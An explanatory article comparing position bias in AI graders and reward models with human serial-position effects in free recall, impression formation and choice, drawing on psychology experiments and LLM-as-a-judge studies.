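# Human list memory and position bias in AI graders and reward models

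## What is position bias in an AI grader, and why compare it with human memory?

An AI grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model used to compare, rank or score pieces of text, usually the outputs of other language models. Position bias is a change in the grader's verdict caused by where a text appears in the prompt rather than by its content. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. The researchers showed GPT-4 an open-ended question with two answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from a smaller open model, Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged the GPT-3.5 answer more detailed and better when it came first, but chose Vicuna's when the researchers swapped the order.

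Order affects people too. Someone who hears a list of words and then tries to repeat it tends to remember the beginning and the end best. Many writers on AI graders have borrowed the terms for this effect, and sometimes the explanation as well. Whether that is justified depends on how closely what graders do matches what memory experiments measure.

### The formats, and where the verdicts go

In pairwise comparison, the grader is given a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Zheng and colleagues describe both formats and their trade-offs. Pairwise comparison soon requires many judgments, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models (ten models make 45 pairs, thirty make 435). Single-answer grading requires fewer, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its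 scores may shift when the grading model changes. Either format can include a reference solution. On a small set of mathematics questions, adding one reduced the cases where GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

Researchers also give graders longer lists. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked graders to pick the best of three answers and showed each set in three orders, so that each answer appeared once in each position. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a grader ranked five responses, which the researchers reshuffled for each call.

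A rubric, meaning a written list of criteria or score levels, can accompany any of these formats. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had graders compare two responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, sometimes with all five criteria in one prompt and sometimes with one criterion per prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that rearranging the score options or the criteria can bias the result, so the order of items in a rubric can affect a grader even when it sees only one answer.

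Developers rely on AI graders because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Mikhailov and colleagues note that graders now influence benchmark rankings and the development of new models.

Some verdicts are used directly in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response earns a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded responses more likely. A reward model is a model whose scores or verdicts supply that reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the usual kind as a learned function that predicts a score for human preference or for quality on a task. A scalar reward model reads one response and returns one number, so its prompt contains no second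 candidate to swap. A generative reward model writes out a verdict, often after reading two or more responses together, in which case it can have position bias like any other pairwise grader. Developers can also use an AI model instead of human labelers to rank the candidate answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It costs much less than human annotation, but Pan and colleagues list position bias among its weaknesses.

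Human oversight of AI systems, meaning checking and correcting what they produce, therefore depends partly on graders, because nobody can read all the output. A biased grader may rank a model wrongly on a benchmark or, in training, reward the worse of two answers many thousands of times. The harm depends a good deal on how the answers are ordered. If the order is random, a preference for the first answer mostly adds noise, but if a laboratory always showed its newest model's answer first, that preference would give the model a consistent advantage.

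### Flip rate and first-pick rate

Suppose a grader judges 100 pairs of answers, sees each pair in both orders, and never declares a tie. It picks the same answer both times for 60 pairs, whichever answer comes first for 30, and whichever comes second for the other 10.

| Behaviour across the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts | Verdicts for the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins twice | 60 | 120 | 60 |
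| First slot wins twice | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Second slot wins twice | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 120 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the grader picks a different winner after the swap, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The first-pick rate is the share of all verdicts that go to the answer shown first when each pair is shown in both orders, here 120 of 200, or 60%. A pair that keeps its winner adds one first pick and one second pick, because the winning answer comes first in one of the two orders. An unbiased grader would therefore have a first-pick rate of 50%, however strongly it favored some answers over others.

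Let *f* be the share of pairs in which the first slot wins in both orders, and *s* the share in which the second slot does. The flip rate is *f* + *s*, and the first-pick rate is ½ + (*f* − *s*)/2, which depends only on the difference between *f* and *s*. If 20 of the 40 flipped pairs had gone to each slot, the flip rate would still be 40%, but the first-pick rate would be 50%. A grader could reach that figure by favouring the first slot on some material and the second slot on other material, so a first-pick rate of 50% does not rule out position bias.

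A high flip rate doesn't prove position bias either, because a grader that tossed a fair coin for every verdict would flip on about half its pairs. To check for this, Shi and colleagues send the same prompt several times and measure how often the most common verdict comes back, which they call repetition stability. If the grader gives the same verdict on every repeat and a different one after the swap, chance is a poor explanation for the flip.

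Papers use several names for these counts and define them somewhat differently. Shi and colleagues define "position consistency" as the share of pairs whose verdict survives the swap, which would be 60% in the example above. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) defines an "inconsistency rate" as the share of verdicts that fail to reverse when the order reverses. Under that definition, a win in one order and a tie in the other count as inconsistent, although the grader never named two different winners. A benchmark that LechMazur (2026) announced on social media gives flips as a share of "decisive" pairs, where the median model flipped on 45% of them and the average first-pick rate was 63%. Two papers can report different flip rates for the same grader just because they treat ties differently.

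A grader whose choice flips when two answers swap places may or may not have preferred one of them to begin with. Always picking the first answer is a harmless way to break a tie between equally good answers, but if one is better, this habit selects the worse answer in one of the two orders. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Suppose a model values option *a* at 5 and option *b* at 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. With *a* first, *a* wins by 5.2 to 5.1, and with *b* first, *b* wins by 5.3 to 5. The model's choices make it look indifferent, even though it values *b* more.

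To tell the cases apart, Yin and colleagues raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and ask many times in both orders. In the example, suppose this adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the option in first place. Then *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall. A model with no preference would average 50%. They call a preference fragile when it exists but the order of presentation can overturn it.

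### What "primacy" and "recency" refer to

The comparison draws on free recall, a memory experiment in which people see or hear a list of items and then report as many as they can, in any order. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, gives the example of a list of random numbers that begins 49, 75 and ends 5, 38. People are more likely to recall those four correctly than the numbers between them. The advantage of the first items is called primacy, and that of the last items is called recency. The textbook explanation, summarised by the reference publisher EBSCO, is that people keep repeating the early items to themselves while the list continues, and that the final items are still in short-term memory when it ends.

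Both words have since acquired other meanings. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people a list of adjectives describing a person and asked what they thought of that person. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) draws on that work to define primacy as early information carrying more weight in the impression people form. This is an advantage in influence, and it can be tested without asking anyone to remember the adjectives. Research on graders adds a third meaning, an advantage in preference. For Shi and colleagues, a grader shows primacy when it prefers the candidate in the first slot. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise applies "primacy effect" to a grader whose majority verdict went to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

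Recall, influence and preference can each point to a different item. A juror may remember the closing speech best, give the most weight to the opening speech and prefer the advocate who spoke in between. Evidence about one of these is evidence about another only if the two are connected, and that connection has to be tested separately.

### How a language model reads a list

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. It stores each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's representation, and updates that representation through a stack of layers. In the attention step, the model draws information from other tokens to update a token's representation. It computes a weight for each token it can use, and tokens with larger weights contribute more. A residual connection carries the existing representation past a layer unchanged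 and adds the layer's result to it, which gives earlier information a direct route to the top of the stack.

Most current language models also have a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In a pairwise prompt, the model can therefore use the first answer when it processes the second, but it processes the first without access to the second. The verdict comes after both answers and can draw on both. *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, a plain-language research summary from MIT, describes how the mask can tilt attention toward the start of a text even when the opening words matter little.

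Free recall differs from grading because the list is gone by the time a person starts to report it, whereas a grader still has every word of both answers in its prompt when it writes the verdict. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) called their own results "perhaps surprising" because attention can technically reach any token as easily as any other.

### Using information and favouring an option

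Those results concern a different problem from the one in the GPT-4 example. Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models answered best when it was near the beginning or the end. The task has a correct answer, and the model fails by not using text it was given. A grader that changes its verdict after a swap, however, may have fully used both answers and still favored one position.

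The name "position bias" covers two problems, which Yin and colleagues separate in a footnote. They study a model's preference for an option because of its place in a list of choices. They distinguish this from the tendency of attention and position encoding to favour certain parts of the input, whatever the text there. That tendency could contribute to the preference, but the direction is hard to guess. A grader that makes poor use of the middle answer in a list of five might overlook its merits and mark it down, or overlook its errors and mark it up. With only two answers, neither is in the middle, so an advantage for both ends of a list does not predict which will win.

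Liu and colleagues compared models' use of information with human list memory. The resemblance is fairly close, since both curves plot success at retrieving something against its position. Zheng and colleagues, writing about graders in the same year, compared position bias with biases in human decision-making and did not mention memory. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) soon combined the two comparisons in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*. They begin by noting that people recall the start of a list better than the rest, citing Asch's study of impressions, but they measure which label ChatGPT chooses when the prompt lists the possible labels in random order. It chose early labels too often. This is a preference among options that were all still in view, and the experiment did not test whether ChatGPT could retrieve early labels better than late ones.

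Morita's review groups the label-choice result with that of Liu and colleagues as "comparable findings", but cautions that the published code always numbered the labels in the order of presentation, so the model may have favoured low numbers rather than early positions. Zheng and colleagues had run into the same problem. Anthropic's Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs when the assistants had their standard names, "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", but in only 11% after the researchers renamed them.

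The way to reduce position bias depends on its cause. If graders change their verdicts when the answers are reordered because they fail to use part of the input, shorter prompts and lists should help, and two brief answers should cause little trouble. If they favor a position even when they use the whole input, shortening the prompt may not help, and the bias could be clearest with two short answers of nearly equal quality.

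## What did free-recall experiments find about position and capacity?

The familiar finding that people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle comes mostly from an experiment that the psychologist Bennet Murdock published in 1962. His 103 participants were students on an introductory psychology course, according to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, and he divided them into six groups. According to the Wikipedia article *Free recall*, three groups had lists of 10, 15 or 20 words at two seconds a word, and three had lists of 20, 30 or 40 words at one second a word. After each list, participants tried to recall the words in any order.

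Every group showed both primacy and recency in recall. Primacy covered about the first four positions and recency about the last eight, with a flat stretch between them on the longer lists. That stretch is about 28 words long on a 40-word list and absent on a 10-word list.

Four years later, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz tested whether the two ends of the curve have the same source. They gave Army enlisted men lists of 15 words and asked for recall either immediately or after a delay of 10 or 30 seconds, during which the men counted aloud to keep them from repeating the words. According to Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2018), recency disappeared as the delay grew, but primacy remained. A 1971 test of the same idea, *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory*, found that list length and the meaningfulness of the words changed recall in the early part of the curve, while delay changed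 only the late part.

### Two stores and rehearsal

If one end of the curve can disappear while the other stays the same, two mechanisms seem more likely than one. The two-store theory gives the textbook explanation a mechanism. In this theory, a word first enters a small short-term store that loses its contents quickly. Each silent repetition there adds information about the word to a long-term store. The first words benefit most because there are few other words to repeat. Counting aloud clears the short-term store, which recall of the last words depends on, but doesn't affect the long-term store.

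In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, Rundus and Atkinson (1969) recorded eight Stanford students rehearsing aloud as they studied lists of 20 nouns. Each noun was on a card shown for five seconds, and the students could repeat any words they liked from the list. On average, they repeated the first word during 6.5 cards, the tenth during 3.0 and the last during only 1.0, its own. They usually repeated about three different words at a time.

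Recall rose with the number of repetitions, even when the comparison was limited to words last repeated during cards 14 to 17 to control for recency. Students recalled 92% of the words they were repeating when the final card was up, and they recalled the last word no more often than the others in that group. So a word benefited from being in rehearsal when the list ended, whatever its position. Rundus and Atkinson rightly describe their support for the theory as correlational, because the students chose what to repeat and may have favoured words they found easy to remember.

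Fergus Craik tested a less obvious prediction of the theory in *The fate of primary memory items in free recall*. The theory's rehearsal buffer holds four or five words, and each new word pushes out an old one, so the last words on a list spend the least time in it. People should therefore recall those words well immediately but poorly later. When Craik asked people to recall all the lists again at the end of the session, they recalled the final words of each list worst.

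### Recency that survives distraction

Robert Bjork and William Whitten (1974) challenged the two-store account by having people do arithmetic before and after every item, whereas Glanzer and Cunitz had people count only at the end of the list. With about 12 to 20 seconds of arithmetic around each item, people should have had no chance to give early items extra rehearsal, and the last stretch should have emptied the short-term store, so the account predicts a flat curve. Bjork and Whitten still found the usual bowed curve and concluded that the two-store account was "certainly incomplete, if not wrong".

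Poltrock and MacLeod (1977), in *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, tried to defend the short-term store explanation of recency with three experiments on 10-word lists, each word surrounded by 15 seconds of distraction. In the first, students counted backwards by threes and were tested immediately on only half of the lists, and they showed no recency. In the second, 22 students were tested after every list, and recency appeared and grew from list to list. The third replaced counting with repeating digits aloud at three a second, so students could not slow down when they wanted to keep a word. Recency appeared again, and over the session the students came to report the last words earlier in their recall. Poltrock and MacLeod concluded that people learn to unload the last few words from the short-term store before losing them. The effect was smaller than Murdock's at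 the same list length and covered fewer words, which is what we would expect if distraction leaves less in the store.

That defence works only if the distraction at least partly failed and people rehearsed covertly while they counted. Poltrock and MacLeod cite other studies in which people did this, but concede that their own procedure cannot test it. Later two-store theories partly conceded the objection. Grenfell-Essam, Ward and Tan (2013), in *The role of rehearsal on the output order of immediate free recall*, note that these theories explain short-term recency with one mechanism and long-term recency with another.

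Poltrock and MacLeod's first experiment is also relevant to graders, which can see the whole list. Half of the students took recognition tests instead of recall tests, marking the words they recognized in a mix of studied and new words. Their curve showed no primacy and rose only slightly towards the end of the list. But students who had been studying for recall tests showed primacy even when they were later given a recognition test. The advantage of the early words therefore came from how people study when they expect to reproduce a list from memory, which no grader has to do.

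### Drifting context

A different theory explains recency without a short-term store. In this theory, people associate each word with their mental context, meaning whatever else was in their mind when the word arrived. This context changes gradually, so at the end of the list it still resembles the context of the last few words and is a much better cue for them than for earlier words.

Howard and Kahana (2001), in *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context*, write the state of context at step *i* as a list of numbers, **t**ᵢ, which changes by the rule

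**t**ᵢ = ρ**t**ᵢ₋₁ + **t**ᵢᴵᴺ

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old context carries over, and **t**ᵢᴵᴺ is the new part. In the simplest version, the new part is random noise, and the expected overlap between the contexts at steps *i* and *j* is ρ raised to the power |*i* − *j*|. Because words compete for recall, a word's chance of being recalled depends on how far its overlap with the present context exceeds that of the other words.

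Some invented numbers show why the placing of the distraction matters. Let ρ be 0.9 per second.

| Procedure | Overlap for the last word | Overlap for the word before it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1 second apart, test after 1 second | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.090 |
| Words 1 second apart, test after 15 seconds | 0.206 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
| Words 15 seconds apart, test after 15 seconds | 0.206 | 0.042 | 0.164 |

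The three rows correspond to Murdock's procedure, Glanzer and Cunitz's, and Bjork and Whitten's. A 15-second delay nearly eliminates the last word's advantage when the words came close together, but leaves a clear advantage when the words were also 15 seconds apart. The illustration has limits. It measures competition by differences (ratios would make the first two rows equal), and in Poltrock and MacLeod's data recency under continuous distraction was weaker than usual. But it reproduces the main point that Howard and Kahana draw from these experiments, that recency depends mostly on how long the final delay is relative to the spacing of the items.

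The theory attributes primacy to rehearsal. Howard and Kahana point out that primacy almost vanishes when rehearsal is disrupted, and that plotting recall by when each word was last rehearsed, rather than when it appeared, leaves only recency. On this view, people recall early words well because they have rehearsed them recently. Rehearsal does not seem to explain a small remaining advantage for the first word. Other theorists suggest that the first word stands out because nothing came just before it, or that people can use the start of the list as a cue.

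Context also helps to explain the order in which people recall a list. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often the one after it than the one before. In *Examining the relationship between free recall and immediate serial recall*, Ward, Tan and Grenfell-Essam (2010) measured this by dividing the number of times people made each jump by the number of times they could have made it. Jumps to the next word in the list averaged 0.50, and jumps to the previous word averaged 0.19. Jumps of two places averaged 0.16 forwards and 0.13 backwards. Most longer jumps were rarer still, except for the jump from the last word of the list back to the first, at 0.21.

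According to Howard and Kahana, recalling a word brings back part of its context, which resembles the contexts of its neighbours on both sides. The drift rule explains why recall tends to move forward through the list, since whatever a word adds to the context carries over to later words but was absent for earlier ones. *Contiguity is limited in free recall* (2016) disputes how much of recall this explains, reporting that the pattern holds locally but that the average distance between consecutively recalled items is large for all except the last items on the list.

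### Memory as a forecast of need

John Anderson and Robert Milson (1989) approached forgetting by asking which memories are worth keeping available. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) sets out the argument. Let *p* be the probability that a person needs a given memory now, *C* the cost of considering it and *G* the gain from finding it. An efficient system would consider memories in descending order of *p* and stop as soon as *C* exceeded *pG*. If *G* were 10 and *C* were 1, the system would ignore any memory with less than a 10% chance of being needed. The claim is only that memory behaves as if it had made the right statistical inference. It doesn't require anyone to do the calculation, even unconsciously.

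To test this, Anderson and Schooler looked at when people need a piece of information again. They used words in the *New York Times*, words that adults spoke to children, and the senders of Anderson's email between 1985 and 1989. Words and names that had appeared recently or often were more likely to appear again. That likelihood fell with time much as human memory does, steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

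Recency follows directly from this theory. Explaining primacy requires the further assumption that rehearsal counts as use, since early words are rehearsed more. Of the three theories, this one applies most easily to a machine because it requires neither silent repetition nor a small store, only experience of a world in which recent things tend to matter. But it gives a grader no good reason to favour either of two answers. The task needs both equally, so a reader that had adapted to grading would treat them alike.

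### What changes as the list grows

Most free-recall experiments use lists of ten words or more, whereas graders often see only two or three candidates. Ward and colleagues' study is especially useful here because it tested the same people on every list length from 1 to 15 words. Each of the 55 participants saw 45 lists, three of each length, in random order, and did not know how long a list was until it ended. They silently read the words on a screen, at one word per second, and then wrote down those they could remember.

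As lists grew from one word to fifteen, the share of words people recalled fell from 99% to 30%, while the number recalled rose from 0.99 to 4.49. The shape of the serial position curve and the word people recalled first also changed.

| List length | Effect of position on recall | Lists on which recall began with the first word | Lists on which it began with one of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|
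| 4 words | None significant | 116 of 165 (70%) | Not separable from the first word |
| 8 words | Primacy and recency about equal | 38 of 165 (23%) | 106 of 165 (64%) |
| 15 words | Both, with recency larger | 18 of 165 (11%) | 119 of 165 (72%) |

As lists grew from four to six words, each extra word lowered the share of recalls that began with the first word by about 17 percentage points.

The word people started with was also related to which other words they recalled. When they began a six-word list with the first word, they recalled the second word 67% of the time and the sixth 53% of the time. When they began with one of the last four words, they recalled the second 32% of the time and the sixth 88% of the time. An averaged serial position curve can therefore hide two different patterns of recall. Rehearsal only partly explains why people start with the first word. Grenfell-Essam and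 colleagues had half of their 60 participants repeat "A, B, C, D" throughout each list, which makes silent rehearsal difficult. Those participants still tended to start short lists with the first word, though less often.

People recalled only 81% of the words on four-word lists, so a ceiling effect does not explain the absence of a position effect at that length. A second experiment, in which participants read the words aloud, also found no significant effect at four words, with 94% recalled. In that experiment recency already exceeded primacy at eight words, so the list length at which the two balance depends on the procedure. Hearing the words may be the reason, since *Common Modality Effects in Immediate Free Recall and Immediate Serial Recall* reports that when people begin with the first word, recency is extended for words they heard and slight or absent for words they read.

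Newer evidence suggests that position effects emerge gradually as lists get longer, rather than at a sharp boundary. Babu, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy effects and value directed recall of sub- and supra-span word lists*, found faint position effects at four and five words and clear ones from seven to eleven. *The Developmental Influence of Primary Memory Capacity on Working Memory* reports that among schoolchildren the serial position curve begins to bend at about three items in the younger year group and four in the older, which suggests that the boundary depends on capacity. When Ward and colleagues showed people all the words again and asked them to restore the original order, accuracy depended on position even with four words, although position had not affected memory for which words were on the list.

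### How much can people hold?

George Miller estimated in 1956 that memory span, roughly the longest list a person can repeat back in the right order, is about seven chunks. A chunk is any group of items that a person already knows as a unit, so the letters F, B and I make one chunk for most Americans. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 for a capacity of about four chunks, based on tasks that give people little chance to rehearse or group the items. The two estimates are compatible, because rehearsal and grouping can stretch a capacity of four to a span of seven.

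Neither number is the count of words that a person produces in free recall, and it is hard to estimate capacity from that count. One proposal is to use the length of the longest list that people recall perfectly. *First direct evidence of two stages in free recall* (2016) objects that one remembered word can prompt another, so even a perfect score may overstate what the person was holding at once. There is also reason to doubt that span and recency depend on the same store. Ward and colleagues recount that when Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch had people hold six digits in mind while studying 16 words, recency remained intact. If both depended on one store with room for only four to seven items, the digits should have left little room for the last words.

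Recall from long lists seems to be limited more by how well people can search their memory than by how much they can store. *Fundamental Law of Memory Recall* (Naim, Katkov and colleagues, 2019) reports online tests with lists of 8 to 512 words, in which each participant recalled one list. To estimate how many words were in memory, the researchers showed people a word from the list beside a new word and asked which they had seen. People who remember the word choose correctly, and the rest guess and are right half the time. So if a fraction *c* of answers is right on a list of *L* words, the number in memory is *M* = *L*(2*c* − 1). A score of 80% would mean that people remembered 60% of the list.

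They then derived how many of those *M* words a person should manage to recall. In their model each recalled word leads to the word most similar to it, or to the second most similar if the search has just come from the first. Sooner or later the search enters a loop of words it has already visited, and recall stops. For long lists the average number recalled comes out as

*R* = √(3π*M*/2) ≈ 2.17√*M*

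The formula predicts that a person will recall about 9 of 16 words in memory (54%), 17 of 64 (27%) and 35 of 256 (14%). Results at two presentation speeds closely matched these predictions, without any parameters fitted to the data. Short sentences such as "Earth is round" gave almost the same results as single words. People evidently fail to recall much that they could still recognise.

### Four predictions for a grader

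If an AI grader took in its candidates as a person takes in a list, and judged them from what it could recall, the experiments would lead us to expect the following.

1. On long lists, candidates in the middle should lose out. If Murdock's figures carried over, the favoured positions would be about the first four and the last eight. An outstanding candidate might still do well in the middle, since Babu and colleagues found that people recall words better when those words earn them more points.

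2. Lists of about four candidates or fewer should show no position effect. That would cover the ordinary pairwise comparison.

3. Filler between the last candidate and the question should remove the last candidate's advantage. The two-store theory expects this of any filler that displaces the candidates from the short-term store. On the context theory the filler must also be long relative to the spacing of the candidates, so a paragraph of unrelated text might be enough after ten one-line answers and make little difference after ten long essays.

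4. As lists grow, the grader should retain a smaller share of the candidates, and recency should outgrow primacy.

How these findings apply to candidate answers depends on what counts as an item, especially for short lists. The experiments used single words and, in Naim and colleagues' case, short sentences, whereas a candidate answer may run to several paragraphs. If a whole answer is one item, a pair of answers is well below the list length at which position starts to matter. If each statement is an item, the pair forms one long list, and the start of the first answer and the end of the second are remembered best. The second answer would then have the advantage, because recency is the larger effect on long lists. Under either reading, these experiments give no reason to expect a strong and general advantage for the first of two answers.

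All four predictions are about recall. They apply to preference only if being better remembered helps a candidate, which isn't true of one remembered mainly for its errors. They also require people to judge after the list ends. People often form an opinion before then, and that opinion may have little to do with what they can recall afterwards.

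## Does memory for a list predict the judgement made from it?

In 1963 Norman Anderson and S. Hubert tested whether the items people remember best from a list have the most influence on their judgement. They used spoken lists of adjectives describing a person, like Asch's. The listeners recalled the last adjectives best, but their impressions did not follow the same pattern. People who only had to judge the person gave most weight to the first adjectives, and this effect faded when they also had to recall the words. Anderson and Hubert proposed that people store an impression separately from the words that produced it.

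Dreben, Fiske and Hastie (1979) ran a fuller test in *The independence of evaluative and item information*. Eighty undergraduates read four descriptions of behaviour for each of several people. Three groups rated the person after every description and recalled all four descriptions after the last rating. Between each rating and the next description, one of these groups rated traits, another did mathematics problems, and the third had no task. Two other groups rated the person only once, after the fourth description, and one of them then took the recall test.

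Recall was much the same in every group tested, with an advantage for the first and last items, but the ratings depended strongly on when students gave them. The latest item had the most effect when students rated after each item, while early items had slightly more effect when they rated once at the end. Dreben and colleagues also found low, nonsignificant correlations between recall of the items and their weight in the impression. These correlations are weaker evidence than the contrast between the recall and rating patterns, since a sample of 80 split five ways could easily miss a modest relationship.

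Four items produced a U-shaped recall curve, which is a little surprising because Ward and colleagues found no significant position effect with four words. A likely reason is that a description of behaviour contains several things to remember.

### Judging on-line and judging from memory

In *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, Hastie and Park (1986) explained such results by distinguishing on-line tasks from memory-based ones. In an on-line task, people form an opinion as the information arrives, but in a memory-based task they form one afterwards from what they can recall, usually because they didn't expect the question. Someone who reads references to fill a job judges the applicant on-line. If a friend later asks whether the applicant would make a good flatmate, the reader has to judge from memory.

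Beauvois and Cambon (1997) describe on-line judgement as a chain. The first piece of information leads to an implicit judgement, which a person may remember after forgetting the information. Each new piece then changes the judgement. To say how much the first piece mattered, the person would have to recall the whole chain. It is easier to rely on a theory of how such information usually affects people, so we shouldn't expect people to report accurately how order affected their judgements.

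Hastie and Park compared five accounts of how memory and judgement might be related:

| Account | What happens | Expected link between recall and judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | People judge from whatever comes to mind | Positive |
| Biased retrieval | People judge first, then recall what supports the judgement | Positive |
| Biased encoding | An early opinion affects what people store | Positive |
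| Incongruity-biased encoding | People think harder about what contradicts their opinion, and remember it better | Negative |
| Independent processing | People store the judgement and the information separately | None |

Availability applies to memory-based tasks, where researchers do find direct correlations between memory and judgement. For example, Tversky and Kahneman found that people judge words to be more frequent when they can remember them more easily. In on-line tasks, any of the other four accounts may hold, and researchers usually find no correlation. A positive correlation is ambiguous because the judgement may have shaped the memory (see the table).

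Prompts for AI graders usually state the task before the answers. If graders resemble people at all here, they are closer to people who form a judgement as they read (on-line judgement). Recall predicts such judgements less well than it predicts judgements made from memory.

### Evidence that memory still matters

Some psychologists think this separation of memory and judgement results partly from how researchers measured memory. Most researchers ask people to reproduce the information they received, although a person may judge from inferences or from a few points that seemed important. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, instead used a self-generated measure, intended to capture what people had in mind when they judged. When the two measures were compared directly, memory was linked to judgement on the self-generated measure but not on the usual recall measure. Moser concluded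 that memory-based judgement may be more common than the literature suggests. This is a fair objection to the claim that memory and judgement are independent, but it doesn't help anyone predict judgements from a serial position curve, which plots the kind of recall that showed no link.

In *Now I like it, now I don't* (Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues, 2011), participants rated the pleasantness of each word in a list as it appeared, then judged the list as a whole. The researchers varied the position of a negative word and sometimes added a filled delay before the overall judgement. The delay made people less likely to recall a negative word in last place and reduced that word's effect on the overall judgement. A purely on-line account does not predict this, since the delay came too late to affect the opinions people had formed as they read the list. The result is also the nearest human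 evidence for the earlier prediction that filler should remove the last candidate's advantage, although here the last item had lowered the overall judgement and the filler raised it.

Apao's doctoral dissertation, *Affect and Memory*, reports more mixed evidence. Eighty people heard two lists of 12 trait words, rated how likeable the person described was and recalled the words. Reading the words more slowly strengthened primacy in the impression and, for the second list, in recall. A 25-second delay weakened recency in recall and, among men only, in the impression. In an earlier experiment, where people rated nonsense words as good or bad, the same delay weakened recency in recall but did not change the position effects in the ratings.

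Research on persuasion has used much longer delays. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave people the two sides of a court case, either together or a week apart, and measured their opinions immediately or after another week. The later side had the advantage when the sides were a week apart and people gave their opinion immediately, and the earlier side had it when people read both together and gave their opinion a week later. Howard and Kahana's drifting context can explain the first result, because only the later side shares much context with the test. It would predict that both sides are almost equally hard to remember in the second case, so the earlier side's advantage there needs another explanation.

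### Updating a belief one item at a time

Recency in influence can also arise without any forgetting. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn showed how in their belief-adjustment model of 1992, in which a person carries forward a current belief and adjusts it for each new item. Let *S* be the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1, and let *s*(*x*) be the strength of an item, positive if it supports the belief and negative if it opposes it. After item *k*, the belief is

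*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ*s*(*x*ₖ)

The weight *w*ₖ depends on how far the belief can still move in the direction of the evidence. In the simplest case, it equals *S*ₖ₋₁ for negative evidence and 1 − *S*ₖ₋₁ for positive evidence. The full model multiplies these by constants for a person's sensitivity to each kind. Negative evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive evidence raises a strong belief less. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

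Suppose a person starts at 0.50 and receives two items:

| Evidence, in order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4, then −0.4 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| −0.4, then +0.4 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| +0.4, then +0.2 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| +0.2, then +0.4 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

When the evidence conflicts, the last item has more influence on the final belief, and when it is consistent, the order makes no difference. Reversing two conflicting items changes the final belief by the product of their strengths, whatever the starting belief. The difference is 0.16 here and would be 0.36 for items of +0.6 and −0.6. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency for conflicting evidence, and a larger effect when the items were further apart in value. The recency persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. Someone who remembered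 both items perfectly would show the same effect if they updated in this way.

The formula describes people who answer after each item. In the model, people who answer only once combine the later evidence and make a single adjustment from an initial impression, which favours early items when the task is short and simple. For complex tasks such as legal cases, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency whether people answer once or after each item, because combining everything at the end is hard and people adjust item by item instead.

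Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested this with a criminal case containing four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Of their 159 participants, 81 gave judgements after every piece and 78 only after each complete set. Those who judged piece by piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who judged whole sets showed no reliable order effect, contrary to Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole, and again there was no detectable order effect (61% against 55%).

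Qiao and Lagnado also asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of guilt by the ratio of those two likelihoods, so the order of the evidence doesn't matter as long as the ratios stay the same. People who judged guilt after each piece broadly followed the rule, given their own estimates and previous beliefs, but still showed recency. Perhaps the same evidence seemed stronger when it came later, or small departures from the rule added up over eight judgements.

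### Choosing among options

In all these experiments, people formed one opinion from several pieces of evidence. A pairwise grader instead has to choose between candidates, and order affects people's choices too. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009), in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, had 142 people taste two, three, four or five wines and name their favourite at the end. Each person's wines were actually all the same, so any preference had to come from order or chance.

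About 70% of the people who tasted two wines chose the first. The first wine also did better than the second and third in the longer sequences. With four or five wines, the last one gained an advantage too, mainly among people who knew a lot about wine.

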